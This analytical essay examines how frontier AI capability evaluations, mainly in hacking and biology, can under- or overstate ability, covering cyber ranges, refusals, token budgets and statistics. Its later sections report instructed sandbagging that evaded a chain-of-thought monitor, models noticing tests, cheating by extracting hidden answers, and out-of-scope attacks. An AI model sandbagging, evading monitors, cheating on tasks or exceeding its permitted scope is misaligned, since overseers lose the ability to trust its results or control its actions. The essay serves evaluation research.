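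The inversion between Medium and Hard could be chance, or it could arise because people are bad at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. AISI has observed that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. The order of difficulty can also change from one model to the next. Lee and Brumley found that the publicly available models got much further with flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format, than with flaws in V8's compiler. The class of flaw made little difference for Mythos Preview, whose 18 complete exploits included both kinds.

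The method still has some use despite these problems. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one anyway. Irregular also combines the levels for several abilities to judge whether a model could carry out a particular attack. If a level underestimates one ability, the assessment could wrongly dismiss every attack that depends on it. Developers can reduce this danger by publishing the success rate at every difficulty level and by checking the predicted order of difficulty against the results of earlier models. I would put more weight on the rise from 34 solved challenges to 86, because it doesn't depend on anyone's predictions of difficulty.

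### Cyber ranges

FrontierCyber tests whether a model can get into a particular product. Real attackers usually have to complete several steps in a row, and failing at one can undo the progress made so far. Irregular tests this with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failed steps. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

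A cyber range simulates a whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports results on The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack path through a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Testers can also compare models that never reach the end by counting the steps each completes. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. However, The Last Ones has a path built into it, so a model that looks hard enough will always find a way forward. The range also has no defensive software and does not penalize models for setting off alerts.

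AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes its design, drawing on the technical report. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separately administered Windows environments for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and automated software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The model starts from a computer with network access but no passwords. It must gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering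 a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Several headlines gave a time of about five hours, which was the fastest run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. All the models were tested with their cyber safeguards off.

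AISI was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is evidence of an ability that a test with a planted route can miss, since a model on The Last Ones could in principle succeed by trying standard techniques until one worked.

The range also had a router configuration error that let the models reach internal services directly, without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in. The models still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal controls, but the results are weak evidence of whether they could have entered from outside, which may be the step at which a real attacker would fail. The error weakens the comparison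 between models less than it weakens the absolute claim, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

Zero Energy comes close to the second condition of OpenAI's Critical tier, which is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can carry out an end-to-end attack on hardened targets using a novel strategy. The router error weakens the case for calling the attack end-to-end. It is also debatable whether the targets were hardened, because AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. But the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

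### A network without defenders

The most serious omission from Zero Energy is a security team that could notice an intrusion, isolate a machine or change the passwords. The automated protection could block some actions, but the models could make any number of conspicuous mistakes that it did not stop.

A simplified calculation shows how much the absence of defenders could matter. Suppose each suspicious action has a 1% chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. An attacker who needs 50 such actions will finish about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and one who needs 300 will finish about 5% of the time. Both would score 100% on a range without defenders. Because stealth doesn't affect the score, a developer relying on this test could even rank two models in the wrong order.

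The time an attack takes matters for the same reason. A security team that always needed 24 hours to detect and stop an intruder would have been in time for at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, whose median length was 42.6 hours, but too late for at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The newer model could therefore have an advantage on a defended network despite its identical success rate, unless it gains speed by acting in ways that are easier to detect. The only direct evidence here on stealth is Irregular's evasion score, which scarcely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra while almost everything else improved.

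The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. These positions are consistent because many organisations have no one watching their networks at night, and an attacker with a cheap tool can afford to fail. If only one attempt in twenty succeeded and each attempt cost $168, each success would cost about $3,400.

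AISI considers its results a minimum, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, because more computing power, better tools or a human guide might well improve a model's performance. The results are a minimum for the models' ability to solve Zero Energy, but not necessarily for their success against a defended company, because active defenders could lower the success rate by more than better tools raise it.

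### How quickly the tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Tests now saturate quickly. In May 2026, the best model in Lee and Brumley's study produced complete exploits for 18 of 41 flaws, and by September Astra had a perfect score. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones for the first time in April, and by July NIST reported that such results were no longer limited to a small set of models. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it, so it was never useful for testing whether the strongest models could succeed.

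Part of the reason is that good tests take a long time to build. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months and a test takes five months to build, models will be able to complete tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time the test is finished. For the test to stay useful for a year after that, its designers would have to aim for tasks about 19 times as long as models could complete when the work began (2^(17/4)).

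A test that no existing model can complete is hard to check. Human experts can review the design, but they miss things. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the goal, and AISI's review missed the router error. By the time a model can expose a test's mistakes, it may also be able to saturate the test.

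Testers can still learn something from a saturated test by measuring more than success. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one took little more than a third of the time and cost less than half as much. Cost and speed affect how many attacks someone can attempt, so these differences are directly relevant to OpenAI's High tier, which concerns scale. They are less useful for deciding whether a model has gained a new ability.

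When developers assign models to capability tiers, saturation is most harmful to rule-out tests. These tests are easier than the threshold, so a model that fails one has probably not reached the threshold. ExploitBench can serve as a rule-out test for the Critical tier, because a model that cannot exploit a known V8 flaw, even when given the patch, is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. A model that passes might be just above the level of the test or far beyond the threshold, and the developer needs evidence from a harder assessment to find out which. For Astra, OpenAI turned to its expert-led assessments, which are more realistic than a benchmark but too slow to repeat on dozens of targets for every new model.

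## When a low score does not show a low ability

A rule-out test works only if a model that has the ability would probably pass it. In the earlier toy example, a new model had a 30% chance of being capable, and its test was one that capable models pass 80% of the time and incapable ones 10%. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable falls to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

If the testers instead stop each run so early that a capable model passes only 40% of the time, the same failure leaves a 22% chance that the model is capable. Someone who sees only the word "failed" can't tell which of these two situations they are in.

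The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance that testers get from a model and the best that anyone could get. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best performance would be. But most of its causes leave signs in the results, and testers can correct for several of them.

### Refusals

A model trained to decline dangerous requests will also decline dangerous test questions, and a grading program marks the refusals as wrong. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI treats a score of 80% as an indication that the model may belong in the High tier. Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

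Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. Astra needed 10 more correct answers to reach 80%. It got 86% of the questions it answered right, so it probably knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 it declined.

Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound on a model's ability. This is the cautious choice, but the bound gets looser as models refuse more, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's scores to these refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation, which is accurate only if the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered.

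It is better to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI reports both versions' scores on three of its new tests for the Critical tier in biology. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals probably did not keep Astra below the threshold on those tests. Classifiers left on by mistake are easier to spot, because they end runs at the first prompt. All fifty of Claude Opus 5.5's runs ended this way under the safeguards for ordinary customers.

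### Token budgets

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model attempting a long hacking task uses tokens whenever it reads a file, reasons or runs a tool, and testers usually cap the total to control costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much higher caps of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from caps 10 to 50 times higher than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

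The effect is larger when AISI expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given probability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the strongest models' 80% horizon on short hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is a rough extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

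A small token budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks, which matter most for a high tier. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

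A fixed cap can also hide progress between models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in hacking, and found that newer models usually had a larger lead over older ones at large budgets. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor at a small budget could wrongly conclude that little has changed.

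In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. On the same trend, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive runs at the 50-million cap cost just under $60, so a run of that length might cost up to $1,500. An attacker with one valuable target could easily afford that, but running 71 tasks five times each could cost an evaluator about half a million dollars.

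If a large share of failed runs ended at the token cap, the budget was probably too small. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports this share for Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. One model reached the cap in 19% of its failed runs and another in about 81%. Most of the second model's failures were therefore unfinished attempts, which are weak evidence of what it could have done with a larger budget.

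To find out whether a larger budget would help, testers can let each run continue to a high cap and then work out what the score would have been under a lower one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison because the model, task and run stay the same. It also warns that a larger budget does not always help. On a benchmark in which models investigate records of past attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Models often used extra tokens on more searches after they had already missed the crucial evidence. AISI thinks that additional computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. If so, a low cap is especially misleading in tests of offensive hacking.

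Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. That is sensible for estimating the cost of attacks, but it can underestimate ability, since a determined attacker may spend well beyond that budget. A test meant to rule out an ability should set its cap where the score has stopped rising, though the score may rise again with a larger budget. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), models gained substantially when the time limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes and less when it rose to 90. In its expert-led assessment of Astra on a hardened browser, OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had set a one-day limit. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack, on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

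### Scaffolds, training and early versions

A large budget helps little without a scaffold that lets the model use it. Models can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack soon exceeds the limit. McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. They also let it submit answers repeatedly, and in their main experiment stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row. They kept these methods simple on purpose, so a developer or attacker who tailored a scaffold to the task could presumably do better.

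A model with a weak scaffold often repeats the same mistake in attempt after attempt. *CyberGym-E2E* found that a failed model did better when restarted with a clean memory and feedback on what had gone wrong than on a plain retry. Without the feedback, models that failed once usually failed again. Five attempts with a weak scaffold can therefore amount to little more than one. Testers can find these repeated mistakes by reading the transcript, the log of the model's reasoning, its actions and its tools' responses. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute uses transcripts to catch problems that would undermine its claims about capability.

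Some models know enough to do a task but handle its format badly. In a test it has since retired, OpenAI asked models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would presumably succeed a fifth of the time, so the zeros probably reflect how the models answered more than what they knew about proteins.

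Testers can check for this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on similar tasks that are not in the test. OpenAI warns that fine-tuning could bring out more ability in Astra than the company observed. However, extensive training may teach the model a new ability instead of revealing an existing one. This distinction matters less for assigning a tier than it might seem, because someone who stole the weights could do the same training if they could afford it.

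A low score can also depend on which version of the model was tested. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Results from very early checkpoints are even less informative. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning.

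### Noticing the test, and failing on purpose

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Astra mentioned this in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 28% of samples at the high setting. Noticing a test could lower a model's score even if the model does not try to fail. On the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Astra often considered whether OpenAI had deliberately made the problem impossible, and a model that concludes this may give up.

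Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI told the model Astra to underperform. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, enough to put it below a cut score of 75%. A second AI system monitored Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong under these instructions, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong. On an internal software-engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which can also see the model's actions, caught about 2%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

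This is evidence of what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that most of its findings on evading monitors come from such tests. Astra did not hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice test when the instructions told it to underperform and mentioned the monitor but didn't ask it to avoid detection. It was also unable to hide long reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing other work, a monitor with access to everything always detected it. That is only partly reassuring, because failing a test on purpose may take much less reasoning than solving a hard problem.

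Sandbagging is hardly a concern for Astra's cybersecurity tier, since its scores were high enough for Critical. It matters more for OpenAI's conclusions that Astra had not reached Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement. In both cases, the fact that the monitor didn't flag sandbagging is only weak evidence that there was none.

The chain of thought is also generally becoming a less useful check. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought tends to be shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and to leave out more of the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, succeeding 61% of the time when its chain of thought was about a thousand tokens long, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers may see even less of the reasoning. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking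 tasks. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors often can't tell a deliberate failure from an honest one by actions alone.

Evaluators can also look for scores that don't fit the rest of the results, such as a new model doing worse than its predecessor on dangerous tasks while doing better on similar harmless ones. But a single drop means little, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

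### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score too low, depending on how the testers count it, although it is usually a reason to suspect that a score is too high. In one ExploitBench test, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with cheating.

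| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a test's ten longest tasks, solving three honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half. If the rate on the longest tasks is 30%, the horizon is shorter than those tasks. If it is 70%, the rate has not yet fallen to half, so the horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the longest task in the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t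 measure it*, METR's longest tasks take a person about a day. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are both well beyond that.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This is a fair rule for giving credit, but as a measure of ability it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether that is true. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

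METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own test contributed little to this conclusion, which may well be right.

Fixing the loopholes, stating more clearly what models may do and rerunning the affected tasks is better than choosing one of the three rules. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, and AISI's tests of Astra offer some support for this. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

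### What to look for in a system card

Before accepting a verdict of "below threshold", a reader should look for:

1. The version of the model tested, whether its safeguards were off, and whether the developer repeated the main tests on the final version.
2. The number of refusals alongside the raw score, or the score of a helpful-only version.
3. The limits on tokens, time and attempts, the score at several budgets, and the share of failed runs that reached a limit.
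4. The scaffolds the testers tried, and whether they fine-tuned the model for the task.
5. The number of runs with cheating, and whether the verdict would change if the testers counted them differently.
6. Evidence that someone read the transcripts of the failures, preferably an outsider with access to the full chain of thought.
7. The number of tasks behind any score of zero, such as the seven challenges at FrontierCyber's Elite level.

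The reader can then compare the model's distance from the threshold with the amount that better elicitation could plausibly add. For example, a model with a 2-hour time horizon on hacking tasks, measured with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, would not be safely below an 8-hour threshold, because AISI's estimate for the strongest models rose sevenfold with a larger budget.

OpenAI's verdict that Astra is below Critical in biology rests on scores that fall short of their thresholds by different amounts. On a test of predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and its helpful-only version 0.45, against an indicative threshold of 0.75. On a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI describes both thresholds as preliminary. A better scaffold or some fine-tuning could more plausibly close the second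 gap than the first, so further elicitation would be more informative on the second test.

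## How much a result changes when the test is repeated

Even with good elicitation, a score changes a little each time someone repeats the test. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In a later post, AISI put the figure at 3 of 10.

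Two results for one model can differ for five reasons:

- Models are partly random, and one early choice can send a long attack down a different path.
- The tasks are only a sample, and another sample might have been easier.
- The grader may make mistakes.
- The configuration may change. This includes the version of the model, the scaffold, the token budget and the reasoning setting.
- A different evaluator may make dozens of small choices differently.

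Running each task more times reduces only the variation caused by the model's randomness. The other four kinds need other remedies, and some don't appear when the same team repeats its own test.

### Ten attempts at the same network

In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of the same model later completed it in 6 of 10. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the observed success rate *p* after *n* attempts is

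√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 3 out of 10, this is about 14 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, here from 2% to 58%. But it works badly with so few attempts. After 0 successes in 10, it would have no width at all, as if the testers had become certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

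where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives about 11% to 60% for the April checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

The two intervals overlap a good deal, but that doesn't settle whether the rates differ. If the checkpoints were equally good and luck decided which of the 20 attempts succeeded, nine successes would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, between two groups of ten about 37% of the time. The doubling could therefore easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

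I still think the newer checkpoint was probably better, mainly because it also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the April version never finished. The comparison on The Last Ones adds a little evidence.

The change from 2 to 3 for GPT-5.5 is even less informative about progress. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 10 is 6% to 51%, which mostly overlaps the interval for 3 out of 10. It is also unclear what AISI counted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's later chart as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which might be a different version of the model, although AISI's text refers only to GPT-5.5. AISI may also have made ten new attempts or revised its count of the original ones. If the two results came from separate sets of attempts with the same model and settings, a reader could pool them into 5 out of 20, with an interval of 11% to 47%, but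 pooling overlapping sets would count some attempts twice. Readers could tell whether pooling is valid if AISI published a log with the model version, date and settings of every attempt.

AISI also reports the average number of steps a model completes, which uses more of the information in each attempt. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's higher average therefore comes largely from its three complete attempts, since the other seven got only about two steps further on average than Opus 4.6 did.

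The 320 steps in ten attempts aren't independent observations, because a model that gets stuck at step 12 also misses the steps that depend on it. The shaded bands in AISI's charts run from the worst attempt to the best, so they tend to widen as AISI adds attempts, whereas a confidence interval would narrow. For several older models, AISI made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 with up to 100 million, so a band that narrows beyond 10 million tokens may only reflect the smaller number of attempts.

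### What a run of failures can rule out

If a model fails all *n* attempts, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty. The evaluator needs 29 straight failures to bring the limit below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

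These limits matter because an attacker can usually try again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain network on each independent attempt. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and may report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). In practice the attacker's chance could be lower, since a security team may notice an early failure and close the route.

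A test's conclusion can depend on a single attempt. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. One genuine success is enough to support that claim, but the Wilson interval for 1 out of 10 is 2% to 40%. If the true success rate is 10%, about a third of all sets of ten attempts would contain no successes, so the institutes could have reported that Kimi K3 failed to complete the range.

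In the same assessment, Kimi K3 didn't produce a complete exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. Here the formula gives an upper limit of about 7% on the share of similar flaws that Kimi K3 could exploit under the same test conditions, not on its chance of exploiting one particular flaw if someone keeps trying. Since all 41 flaws are in the same browser engine, the limit is also weak evidence about other software.

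### Average success and success at least once

Testers can summarise repeated attempts by the average success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, or by the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, often called pass@k. If attempts at a task are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

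SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, shows how far the two measures can diverge. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Solved in a single attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 55.9% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 96% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain tasks. If the 55.9% and 68.7% figures come from the same attempts, it succeeded in about 81% of its attempts at the tasks it solved at least once, and in none of its attempts at the other 31%.

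This limits the earlier calculation about the attacker who makes 20 attempts. A 10% chance of breaking into one particular network grows to 88% over 20 attempts. But an average of 10% across ten networks could also mean that the model always breaks into one and never into the other nine, so repeated attempts on those nine would achieve nothing. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the developer publishes results for each task as well as the average.

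The number of attempts alone can change a score considerably. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools five attempts, compared with Lee and Brumley's three, and gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs code of its choice in any of them. If Astra's 39.0% on the newer flaws is an average over single attempts, the same performance could score about 92% under OpenAI's rule, but only if Astra's failures were spread evenly over the flaws.

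An attacker with one valuable target and plenty of time cares more about whether the model succeeds at least once than about its average success rate. The average matters more to someone who will get only one chance or who is estimating the cost of many attacks.

### Too few tasks

According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. In April, AISI had reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which is higher than GPT-5.5's 71.4%, but AISI may have changed the tasks between the two reports.

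With 105 independent attempts, the standard error of GPT-5.5's score would be 4.4 percentage points. But five attempts at one task aren't independent, because a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes evaluation data as nested: attempts belong to tasks, and tasks belong to broader areas of ability. If a test has *J* tasks with the same number of attempts at each, the standard error that takes account of this grouping is

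√(Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)² / (*J*(*J* − 1))),

where *x*ⱼ is the model's success rate on task *j* and *x̄* is the average over all tasks. The same formula works for families of similar tasks, such as several flaws in one program. The tester treats each family as a single group, provided the families are about the same size.

Another way to get roughly the same result is to multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If *ρ* were 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, the standard error would rise from 4.4 to 8.1 points, and the 105 attempts would contain as much information as about 31 independent ones. Making 50 attempts at each task instead of five would reduce the standard error only to 7.7 points. Doubling the number of tasks, with five attempts at each, would reduce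 it to 5.7.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score alone if both attempt the same tasks. The tester can subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each task and apply the formula to the differences, which cancels out the difficulty the models share. A lead of three successes would still be very weak evidence in most cases.

When it estimates time horizons, AISI uses resampling to account for attempts being grouped by task. It draws tasks at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, then draws attempts within each task and recalculates the estimate. It does this 1,000 times and uses the spread of the results as its interval. The method reflects both the luck of individual attempts and the choice of tasks, but it can't make up for tasks missing from the suite. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved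 all six on every attempt, so the upper limit of its estimated time horizon is very uncertain. AISI needs more long tasks to reduce that uncertainty, because further attempts at these six would add almost no information.

### Mistakes that repetition doesn't reveal

A grader can push every score in the same direction. If it passes a share *f* of the attempts that really failed and rejects a share *r* of those that really succeeded, a model with a true success rate of *p* will score on average

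*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *f*, the share of failures scored as successes, is 5%, a model that never succeeds will score about 5%, which could ruin a test meant to show that a dangerous ability is absent. If *r*, the share of successes scored as failures, is 10%, a perfect model will score about 90%.

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in the engines that run code on web pages. The model has to submit a demonstration that triggers the flaw, and the public grading program runs this demonstration on several versions of the engine. OpenAI found that the program couldn't reliably trace the fault to the right part of the source code. It replaced the program with an AI agent that reads the model's work and checks whether repairing the suspected code stops the demonstration from working. An AI grader can give different verdicts on the same piece of work, so testers should have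 it grade some attempts twice and have a person check a sample. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable AI graders are.

Configuration errors are also easy to repeat. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations for use by clinicians. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks later, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results in the system card to correct a misconfiguration, and the score is now 64.7%. The correction raised Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.5%, from 2.9 to 4.2 points.

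This error had minor consequences because it was small, it made Astra look worse, and HealthBench doesn't determine a capability tier. A similar error in a hacking test could matter if the model's score were close to the cut score. To find such errors, someone has to inspect the settings or set up the test again from scratch.

Two legitimate configurations can produce different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published result on the newer ExploitBench flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Astra's score of 39.0% is about seven times the lower figure and 3.4 times the higher one. The lower figure may be fairer for customers comparing products, but the higher one is better for assigning a tier,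 since the tier depends on what the model can do at any setting.

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold (the software around the model) and run. That may be true when the settings are nearly the same, but larger changes can have much larger effects. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 63% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a more powerful one. A margin of error calculated from repeated runs with one scaffold would not include the score from the other.

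### Two evaluators and one test

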